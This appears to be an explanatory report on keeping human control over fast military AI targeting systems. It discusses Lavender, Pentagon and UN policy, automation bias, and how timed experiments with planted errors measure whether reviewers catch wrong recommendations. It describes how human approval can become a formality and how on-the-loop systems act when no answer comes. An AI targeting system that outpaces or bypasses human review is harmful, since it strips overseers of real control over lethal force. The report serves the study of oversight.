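# Testing Human Control over Fast Military AI in Simulations under Time Pressure

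## Human control and the speed of military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and propose attacks, and some weapons can complete an attack without further human action. Governments broadly agree that people must keep control of such systems, but disagree about what control consists of. Control takes time, but armed forces buy these systems partly to save time. Some researchers study this tension in simulations. They seat people at a mock-up of the equipment, give them machine recommendations under time pressure, and record which mistakes they catch.

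In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and reviewing dozens a day. According to the magazine, officers often checked only that the target was a man. The Israeli military rejected this description. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

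An interview cannot show whether the officer would have caught the wrong names with a minute, or ten minutes, instead of twenty seconds. Can trials show how much time the officer needs, and how many names a day are too many?

### Advice, autonomy and the clock

Lavender, as the officers described it, was a decision-support system, software that recommends a target or action and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A system with a person in the loop acts only if that person approves, while a system with a person on the loop acts unless that person stops it. The difference matters most when time runs out. If the operator is still thinking at the deadline, an in-the-loop system does not act, and the operator may lose the target or let an incoming missile through, whereas an on-the-loop system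 acts as if the operator had consented.

Software that only gives advice can still lead to an attack. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, give the example of software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile. It doesn't fire weapons, but people further down the chain may well use force based on its output.

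The decision window is the time between a machine's recommendation and the last moment at which a person can still change the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The crew want to destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the ship, so they have the 67 seconds it takes to cover the first 20 kilometres. The computer needs 15 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the ship's interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, which leaves the operator 44 seconds. If the missile flew three times as fast, it would reach the 5-kilometre line in 22 seconds, and the operator would have no time to decide because the computer and interceptor together need 23.

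The Gaza officer's 20 seconds per name depended on how many names there were and how many people were checking them, whereas the ship operator's time limit was set by an incoming missile. One officer working an eight-hour shift without a break can check 1,440 names at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. A commander can allow more time per name by accepting fewer strikes or assigning more officers, so a trial result could change practice directly. If a trial showed that the ship's operator had too little time, the remedy would have to be an earlier decision or a better radar.

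Extra seconds help only if people use them to check the machine's output, and automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied this bias in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as when the software labels a bus as a missile launcher and the operator approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the software correctly identifies a launcher but misses the ambulance parked beside it, and the operator never looks for one. A fixed number of extra seconds will probably do less for omissions, because searching for whatever the software missed has no natural end, unlike checking a recommendation against the evidence for it.

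### What makes control meaningful

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people can understand, direct and stop a system's use of force, and can answer for it. Its exact content is disputed. The British campaign group Article 36, which brought the phrase into the diplomatic debate in 2013, argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without clearly understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

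The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

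Under this theory, having a person trigger the weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. A weapon that reliably broke off its attack when civilians appeared could meet the tracking condition with nobody watching. An officer who approves every name on a target list adds nothing to tracking, because the attack would go ahead even if a man on the list were a medic. Experimenters can test for tracking by changing a decisive fact like this and checking whether the outcome changes. The theory is harder to turn into a rule, because its two conditions do not by themselves specify how reliable the response must be, or whose reasons should prevail when a commander wants speed and an operator wants certainty.

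Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, explicitly make time a condition of human control. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, and hold that people must make all such decisions, though a machine may carry out one that people have already made. People must also have the conditions for deciding, including enough time, enough information and an awareness of the situation. By this standard, an operator who is asked to decide too late never had control, even if the official procedure assigned them the decision.

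Van Diggelen and colleagues separate human control by when it happens. In prior control, people set instructions and limits before the moral problem arises. In real-time control, they act as the decision arises, for example when an operator takes over a robot and steers it by hand. People setting limits in advance have time to deliberate, but they know less about an event the further off it is. An operator acting in real time can have the facts, if someone passes them on, but may not have time to deliberate. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

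The authors find no sharp boundary between a machine carrying out a human decision and a machine making its own, and they leave the line to expert judgement. Their examples run along a scale. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a decision its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes on recognising a certain acoustic signature works from a looser description of its target, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat works from a looser one still.

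For the ship facing the faster missile, prior control is the only human control left. The captain can decide hours earlier that, in this stretch of sea, the system may fire at anything that flies low and fast towards the ship. That decision is only as good as the captain's guess about what will turn up, and the captain may not have considered a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A trial that times only the operator's last seconds will miss this prior control. To test it, experimenters would have to let commanders set the limits and then confront them with a situation they had not foreseen.

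### The American rule

US policy uses the term "human judgment" where others use "human control". The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment does not require manual control and can consist of a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

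Testers are required to show that a weapon's hardware and software work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If the way the system operates changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must test it again. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and their training must cover the system's limits in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

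The Pentagon's directive sets no minimum time for human judgment, leaving the matter to the word "appropriate". Its timing rule covers how long the weapon takes to complete an engagement, so a weapon could comply even if its supervisor had no time to notice a mistake. The directive applies to weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover a program that gives names to an analyst but controls no weapon.

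The 2023 version was still the policy in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that it should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

### The talks at the United Nations

International negotiators have not produced a number either. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. An expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week. The agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference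 of the High Contracting Parties*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November the member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

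In 2025, delegations worked through a list of questions, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, about what should determine the "amount and timing" of human control and whether people can exercise it before a system selects its target. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" or that it can disable itself. They should also exercise control in advance by limiting the weapon's targets, its area, how long it operates and how many attacks it can make on its own. The draft also asked states to test weapons with realistic simulations and to take measures against automation bias. It is a guide only to what the negotiators discussed, since Austria's delegate complained in September that important paragraphs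 had disappeared from the final text after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes.

Russia's delegate told the same meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law of war, and that states should choose the forms and methods of that control for themselves. A state with this view could accept the principle of human control and still reject any common minimum time.

### Why armed forces want speed, and what critics fear

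Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without constant human direction. An enemy may jam the radio link to the operator. There may be more robots than people to steer them, as in a swarm. Events may also move too fast for a human operator, as in cyber operations or defence against hypersonic missiles. The third reason reflects an older doctrine, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd made famous, that the side that observes, decides and acts faster leaves its enemy responding to a situation that has already changed. Those who hold this view also see delay as a moral choice, because a crew that waits for a review while a missile approaches may die. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that a badly defined ban could place "irresponsible restrictions" on the forces of states that obey it. Russia's delegate went further, arguing that autonomous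 weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that the law of war exists to limit.

Critics fear that the human decision will survive only as a formality. The officer who described the 20-second checks claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, because when a machine is usually right and the queue is long, careful checks look like wasted time and people check less. A person is still on record as having approved every strike, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a fault in the design. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Critics cite the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and the use of AI in the 2026 war on Iran.

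Advocates of speed and their critics disagree partly about values, such as how many of their own soldiers' lives a slower and more careful strike is worth, and a trial cannot settle that. They also disagree about whether more time helps operators catch wrong recommendations, which experimenters can measure. If operators given 20 seconds missed half of the wrong recommendations and operators given two minutes missed very few, advocates of speed would have a reason to slow down wherever the enemy does not force a quick decision. If both groups missed the same number, a minimum review time would achieve little, and critics would have to look for a remedy elsewhere, perhaps in the workload, the interface or the limits that commanders set beforehand.

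## How human control under time pressure can be measured

A person judging a machine's recommendation has to notice it, understand what it proposes, check it against the evidence and act. The person can change the outcome only by finishing all these steps within the decision window, so a trial can begin by counting how often that happens.

### Time required and time available

R differs between crews and between cases, so an average can mislead. Suppose ten crews in a simulator face the missile from the earlier example, which left the operator 44 seconds, and they need 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 38, 48, 52 and 55 seconds. The average of 35 seconds is within the limit, but three of the ten crews respond too late. Results should therefore be reported as the share of runs in which R was no greater than W, which is 70 per cent in this example.

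W also varies. A missile flying at 400 metres a second instead of 300 would leave the operator 27 seconds, and only four of the ten crews would decide in time. If the two speeds were equally common and the crews' decision times stayed the same, the crews would decide in time in 55 per cent of attacks.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also compare the time a task requires with the time available. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the chance that plant operators will make a mistake. The NRC also paid a national laboratory to ask experts how to calculate the probability that a task takes longer than the operators have. Analysts usually reduce the time required to one number, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, according to *Estimating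 the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024). They get it from walkthroughs, recorded training exercises and interviews with experienced operators. The paper warns that a single number can hide the risk from differences between crews.

A decision made in time can still be wrong, so the NRC method combines the chance of running out of time with the chance of a mistaken judgement, which depends on things like training, fatigue, interruptions and how familiar the situation is. If a crew finishes in time in 90 per cent of cases and judges 80 per cent of those correctly, it makes a correct and timely decision in 72 per cent of all cases.

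Experimenters have to run the same task with several time windows and record accuracy for each, because people hurry when they know time is short and may do so by checking less. A single measurement of R taken without a time limit therefore can't be compared with every window. Some windows should be long, because a run that stops at 44 seconds shows that three crews needed more time, but not whether they needed 48 seconds or three minutes.

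### How many recommendations a team can check

If k officers check a target list for a period T, they have kT of reviewing time in total. If they must deal with all n recommendations that arrive in that period, they can spend an average of at most kT/n on each. For example, five officers who receive 60 recommendations in 10 minutes can spend an average of at most 50 seconds on each (5 × 600 ÷ 60).

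In practice, reviewers will have less than 50 seconds per recommendation. If opening a file and recording a decision takes 10 seconds, 40 remain for thinking. If two people must check every recommendation independently, each has 25 seconds, including clerical work. Recommendations may also come in bursts. If 30 of the 60 arrive in the first two minutes and cannot wait, the average for those 30 falls to 20 seconds.

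The formula can also be used to calculate how many recommendations a team can check and how many reviewers it needs. If trials showed that a sound check takes two minutes, five reviewers could check 25 recommendations in 10 minutes, and a commander who wanted all 60 checked in that time would need 12 reviewers.

Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that the number of options a system produces, relative to the time people have to examine them, may be a key limit on human control. When a system produces recommendations faster than people can review them, an armed force can leave some unused, spend less time on each, or have more junior staff review them with a checklist. The last two responses reduce human approval to a formality, which Faris calls "nominal authorisation". On this account, the worst loss of control can occur with software that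 only gives advice. Faris relied on secondary sources, many of them press reports, and offers no general threshold, so the argument supports measuring review time but does not establish how much is enough.

### Why experimenters plant errors

In a simulation, experimenters can insert recommendations they know are wrong and see which ones people reject. Correct recommendations can't show whether anyone checked them. If one officer studies 100 correct recommendations before approving them and another approves them all without reading, their records and results are identical. Only a wrong recommendation can distinguish the two officers, and only if someone knows it is wrong. In a war, people may not learn this until months later, if ever.

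Even experts may miss such errors. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of diagnostic advice, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from a computer or from a colleague.

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. Experimenters need both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect error-detection rate. If 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, for example, that reviewer catches all 50 but also rejects the 950 correct ones.

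| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Share of all decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Detects 60% of errors, falsely rejects 10% | 20 | 95 | 88.5% |
| Detects 80% of errors, falsely rejects 10% | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 950 | 5.0% |

The officer who approves everything makes the right decision more often than either reviewer who checks, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of control when the machine is usually right. Real people can also score lower than they would by approving everything. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a 2025 experiment in which participants helped by face-recognition software were less accurate than the software alone at every level of time pressure.

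Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The reviewer with 80 per cent detection stops 40 wrong attacks and gives up 95 correct ones, or about 2.4 for each error caught. That trade-off may be good when the targets are people in their homes but terrible when they are incoming missiles. A trial can measure the ratio, but someone outside the trial has to decide whether to accept it.

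A reviewer can also catch errors by luck. Someone who rejects every tenth recommendation at random will detect 10 per cent of the errors and falsely reject 10 per cent of the correct recommendations. The gap between the two rates is zero, which means their decisions do not depend on whether the machine is right. The reviewer who detects 80 per cent of the errors and falsely rejects 10 per cent of the correct recommendations has a gap of 70 percentage points.

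Late answers affect the results differently in the loop and on the loop. Suppose the reviewer with 80 per cent detection runs out of time on one recommendation in ten, whether it is right or wrong. The reviewer then checks 45 errors, catches 36 and misses 9. In the loop, unanswered recommendations do not lead to attacks, so there are still only 9 wrong attacks, but the armed force loses about 180 correct ones. On the loop, unanswered recommendations go ahead, so the 5 unreviewed errors bring the number of wrong attacks to 14, and the force loses only about 85 correct ones. Because the same reviewer produces such different results, a trial has to record what the system does when no answer comes.

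The evidence on the screen must be enough to expose a planted error, or else a rejection is only a guess. Participants who meet a wrong recommendation every minute will probably look harder than officers who meet one a week, so frequent errors may inflate the detection rate. But rare errors make the rate imprecise, since with only five, one answer changes it by 20 percentage points. The face-matching researchers found no significant rise in accepted errors under greater time pressure, and suggested that their simulated software may have made too few mistakes to show one.

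Giving operators wrong recommendations tests only for errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice. To test for errors of omission, experimenters have to leave something out of the AI's output, such as an ambulance beside a launcher, and see whether operators look for it.

### Three components of control

Detection rates measure whether people catch mistakes, but not whether they feel in charge, and they are hard to apply where the right answer is disputed. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, several of whom also drew the distinction between prior and real-time control, tried a broader approach. *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (2025) splits meaningful human control into three components.

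Subjective control is the feeling of being in control of what the human-machine team does. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow an outside authority's rules, such as medical guidelines or a military's rules of engagement. Moral control is the ability to make the team act according to one's own moral values, which matters when the rules do not clearly determine what to do. The researchers do not claim that these are the only kinds of control, and they expect the three to influence one another.

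The researchers tested the measures on medical triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for everyone. The experiment ran in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration intensive care and the public was arguing about how to do it. Twenty-one volunteers took part, 11 women and 10 men, with an average age of 27. All had higher education, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked or studied in medicine.

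Each volunteer played a physician on duty and sorted 16 fictitious patients per round. The hospital had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited room for treatment at home. Patients kept arriving, some grew worse while they waited, and a patient could die before the volunteer decided. Each patient had a card showing the severity of their symptoms, their fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession, and a short story about them. The volunteers had a printed copy of simplified guidelines based on those of the Dutch authorities.

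Everyone did the first round alone. They then answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. After that they did three more rounds, in random order, with a software agent in a different role each time:

- The agent showed statistics about other patients and gave advice, and the human made every decision.
- The human and the agent divided the patients. The agent alerted the human when it could not offer the care it preferred because the beds were full, and passed on patients whose scores were too close to separate.
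- The agent decided about every patient by itself, following the guidelines and the values that the human had stated beforehand.

The third design is a form of prior control. The agent gave each patient 1 to 3 points for severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four social factors. Patients who scored 3 or more went to intensive care, those who scored from 2 up to 3 got a ward bed, and the rest went home. In the paper's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 and a married female nurse of 62 arrive with the same moderate symptoms and low fitness. The librarian scores 1.2 and goes home, while the nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

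The researchers measured subjective control with four statements that participants rated on a five-point scale, such as whether they had found it hard to keep an overview. They also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how content they were with the decisions. For normative control, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience marked in advance which of the three options complied with the guidelines for each of the 64 patient cards. A team's score was the share of its decisions that the nurse had marked as compliant. For moral control, a decision scored +1 if it agreed with the participant's stated values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated to them.

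### What the triage experiment found

Scores on the control questionnaire did not differ significantly between the four rounds (χ² = 6.17 with 19 participants in a Friedman test, which compares rankings), and neither did contentment with the decisions, which averaged 3.1. Participants generally reported a good overview and not too much time pressure, but also called the task difficult, and some told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing.

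The paper's abstract nonetheless reports that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work, and its conclusion describes the subjective measures as sensitive to team design. The differences appeared only in answers to questions that did not ask people to rate their control. When the agent decided everything, people found the task less likeable and less believable, and they felt a lighter moral burden than in any other round. Those answers may well reflect how involved people were.

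Over all rounds, 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines, but compliance varied with the design. It was highest when the human and agent divided the patients and second highest when the agent advised. It was lowest when people worked alone, though not significantly lower than when the agent decided everything. The advice and shared-work designs also had the most surviving patients, according to the simulation's simple health model.

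Participants followed the guidelines least when working alone, even though they had full authority over every decision. Full authority did not give them normative control, and some help from a machine may have increased that control. Practice may also explain the difference, because every participant did the solo round first and had already sorted 16 patients before working with an agent. Randomizing the order of the other three rounds protects the comparisons among those designs from this effect, but not the comparison with working alone.

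The researchers made four sets of 16 patients and tied each set to one round, so participants saw each set under only one design. The sets were meant to be similar, but if one contained easier cases, its design would look better than it was. Rotating the sets between designs would have removed this doubt.

The moral measure failed, with average scores of −0.02, 0.12, −0.22 and −0.14 in the four rounds, which together do not differ from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues mostly blame the questions about values, which they think were too abstract to make people reflect deeply, but that can't be the whole explanation. The −0.14 came from the round in which the agent applied the participant's own answers by formula, and the researchers scored its decisions against those same answers, so it should have scored above zero even if the answers were shallow. A more likely cause is that severity and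 the shortage of beds decided most cases, leaving little room for values to affect the outcome. A better test would use pairs of patients who differ only in the factor the participant cares about.

The researchers list further limits. The study had few participants, and none had medical training. Each decision changed the beds available for the next patient, so no two participants faced quite the same choices. Participants rated their feelings from memory after each round, and the researchers now doubt that such scales capture what people felt at the time.

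The experiment's largest gap on review time is that the researchers did not vary the pace of arrivals, so the results cannot show how control changes as people get more or less time. The researchers warned participants that the agent's advice might contain errors, but they did not plant known errors and count how many of them participants rejected, so the experiment gives no error-detection rate. Timed studies with simulated drone operators come closer to measuring that rate.

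### Feeling in control without having it

The same TNO group had tried the task a few months earlier with seven health professionals, four of them volunteers with triage experience and three hospital staff (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). The professionals thought aloud while they sorted patients under the same three designs, always in the same order, and then gave interviews. They rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

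With an advising agent, the professionals said they had adequate control and that all their decisions fitted their own values and the guidelines. Yet when the advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". But van der Waa and colleagues had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts, who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds.

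The agent offered explanations that might have exposed this, but hardly anyone read them during the task. One professional complained that the text took too long to read. Another, who was watching the agent decide by itself, said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". In interviews afterwards, all the professionals called the explanations useful. An experimenter who relied only on those interviews would have concluded that the explanations supported human control, so trials should also log which information people open and for how long.

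When the agent decided everything, the professionals felt they had no control, even though it was following values they had stated. A questionnaire could therefore understate prior control, since people may not feel the effect of decisions they made earlier. In this case the professionals were probably right, because their prior control consisted of answers to four questions, each of which moved a patient's score by a quarter of a point, and they could not overrule the result.

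*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared feelings with behaviour more directly. The experiment, at Delft University of Technology, put 24 drivers in a simulator with automated steering. Each of eight automated runs included a planted error, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and the driver had to correct it. The researchers timed the driver's response and, after every run, asked for ratings from 1 to 10 on statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

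George and colleagues expected quicker reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.01). They suggest that reacting late requires a bigger turn of the wheel, and that a bigger movement feels more like control. Overconfidence is another possible reason, but it fits poorly with the finding that drivers both reacted faster and felt more in control when they and the automation steered together than when they had to take over completely.

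Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when the steering wheel resisted them less, although the car followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to anyone. Similarly, the designer of a targeting interface could raise officers' ratings of control by making it smoother, without making it any easier to stop a wrong strike.

The researchers treat these findings as preliminary because the sample was small and came from one university. The drivers were also alert to failures, since the instructions warned of them and every automated run contained one. Still, the two studies are reason enough not to accept a questionnaire as proof of control, but to use it as a second measurement beside the detection rate. Officers who feel in control but miss most of the errors are in a more dangerous position than those who miss as many and know they are struggling, because only the latter are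 likely to ask for more time.

### Following the rules by luck

Compliance can also mislead. Van den Bosch and colleagues call it a weak measure because a team may follow the guidelines by coincidence. With three options per patient, random choices would comply a third of the time if the nurse had accepted one option for each patient, and more often if the nurse had accepted several. The 54 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

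Scoring can also penalize good judgment. The nurse judged each patient separately and did not know how many beds were free. Under the answer key, a participant broke the guidelines by putting a seriously ill but fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The researchers believe many participants did this and did more good overall, though their data cannot confirm it. If they are right, some of the participants who understood the situation best lost points. A military trial would have the same problem scoring an officer who delays a permitted strike because a better opportunity is coming.

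Experts interviewed for *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) made the general point that an outcome, whether good or bad, does not prove whether people had control.

Experimenters can reduce the role of luck by running the same cases with the human's input switched off. The triage experiment came close to this, because the agent that shared the patients with a human and the agent that decided alone used the same scoring rules. Compliance was higher when a human handled some of the patients. This is probably the study's best evidence that human involvement changed anything, although it is weaker because the patient sets differed. In the invented case of 1,000 recommendations, the system working alone would carry out 50 wrong attacks. If a reviewer reduces that to 10, the reviewer has prevented 40. If there are still 50, the reviewer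 has prevented none, even if the log shows 1,000 human approvals.

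## Timed experiments on decisions to use force

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) compared two time limits for a simulated decision to kill. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, nine of them women, played drone pilots deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half, and worked both with and without an AI adviser. If they did not answer in time, the next scenario began.

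### Four seconds or fifteen

Each participant faced 180 scenarios of three kinds. In a third, the case for attacking was clear, because enemies were present and civilians and infrastructure were not at risk. In another third, attacking was clearly wrong, because there were no enemies or because the likely harm outweighed the military gain. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would kill enemies but could well harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

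Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the scenarios where the case for attacking was clear, 1.8 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60.3 per cent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked.

Four seconds seems to be enough for an obvious decision, at least among the decisions that people completed. The 95.8 per cent attack rate in the clear, justified cases is an average over both time limits, so even if participants made every mistake in the 4-second blocks, they still attacked in about 92 per cent of those cases there. The researchers do not report how many 4-second decisions went unanswered, which would be the most direct measure of whether the window was long enough. They also do not say whether the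 clock ran while participants read the scenario.

The analysis of attacks probably covered fewer than 36 people. Results of this kind of test include two numbers called degrees of freedom, and dividing the second by the first gives one less than the number of participants. The numbers are 1.02 and 27.68 for the attack rates, which implies about 28 people, and 1 and 33 for the responsibility ratings, which implies 34. Salatino and colleagues do not explain the difference. If they excluded people who had missed too many deadlines, they removed the participants whom time pressure affected most.

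An attack rate is also a poor measure of reliance on the AI. Suppose participants would attack in 60 per cent of the dilemmas on their own, and the AI recommends attacking in 60 per cent too, though not exactly the same ones. If participants always obey it, their attack rate stays at 60 per cent even though the AI is making every decision. Salatino and colleagues do not report what the AI recommended or how often it was right, so its lack of effect on the attack rate is weak evidence about whether people followed it.

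### Feeling less responsible

After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). The average rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. It was 70.8 with the 4-second limit and 73.3 with the 15-second limit. In the dilemmas alone, it was 70.3 with the shorter limit and 73.8 with the longer one.

These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition. The AI lowered the ratings more than twice as much as the loss of 11 seconds did. Salatino and colleagues take the drop under time pressure as support for the idea that haste can lead to over-reliance on machines, but a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed any advice.

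The drop still matters because an officer who feels that the machine shares the blame may check it less carefully. The researchers cite another of their studies, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Scientific Reports, 2025), as further evidence that people feel less responsible when they work with AI.

Cadets may also give the rating they think an officer ought to give. Salatino, Prével and colleagues noted in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023) that social expectations can distort such ratings, so they added an indirect measure to that earlier experiment with 31 cadets. They asked participants to estimate the time between their action and its outcome, because that interval tends to feel shorter when people act intentionally.

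The 2023 experiment also had dilemmas that the researchers could score. The screen showed a radar grid with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and at most one enemy. Sparing the enemy led to five allied deaths, while attacking put any allies close to the enemy at risk. If an attack has a probability p of killing one group of ten, it kills 10p allied soldiers on average, so it saves allied lives only when p is below one half. Adding civilians and infrastructure made the 2025 dilemmas more realistic but left no agreed answer for counting mistakes.

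### Obviously wrong advice

In a follow-up preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again played drone operators under high or low time pressure, with and without an AI. This time the researchers made some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong.

Participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when the AI helped them, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure, though they appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. The researchers conclude that time pressure affects moral decisions less than earlier work suggested.

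If that is right, the longer time limit did not prevent bad advice from harming people's decisions. This is evidence against a small increase in review time as a remedy for automation bias. The experiment did not test a large increase, because no one had minutes to investigate.

The choice of errors may also explain the result. A person can reject an obviously wrong suggestion almost at once, so extra time would probably help more with subtle mistakes. In a vehicle-control experiment that Salatino and colleagues cite, people caught fewer of the machine's errors when hurried.

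The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* describes how the researchers chose their scenarios. Five officers assessed 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target, the risks to civilians, infrastructure and allied troops, and the consequences of acting or waiting. They classed 30 as clear cases and 55 as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 dilemmas in which at least one officer would attack. The second group chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time.

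Each block of the 2025 experiment also had 15 scenarios of each kind, so it probably used the same set. If so, participants may have seen every scenario four times, and people need less time to decide when they recognise a scenario. Participants would also have attacked in the dilemmas three times as often as the expert officers, and that gap of 40 percentage points would be a strong reason not to treat cadets as stand-ins for experienced officers. The two designs are so similar that some of the same people may have taken part in both, so the preprint should not count as independent confirmation.

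### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers call a result statistically significant when data like theirs would be unlikely if there were no effect. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. The data may be equally compatible with a large effect, especially in a small sample.

When Salatino and colleagues planned their 2023 experiment, they calculated that 28 participants would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. One such experiment in five would therefore miss an effect of that size, and more would miss a smaller one. The later analysis of attacks under time pressure also appears to have covered about 28 people. Its design was different, so the calculation does not apply exactly, but it gives an idea of how easily a study of that size can miss a real effect.

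*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, illustrates the problem with fuller data. The study tested software that labels the people and objects in a video. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners, operating a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet saw 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and produced an object. Shooting was correct if the object was a rifle or a gun, and wrong if it was a camera or a phone. Some clips had a correct label, some had an incorrect one and some had none.

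In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for 27 new participants. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

| Label on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
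|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

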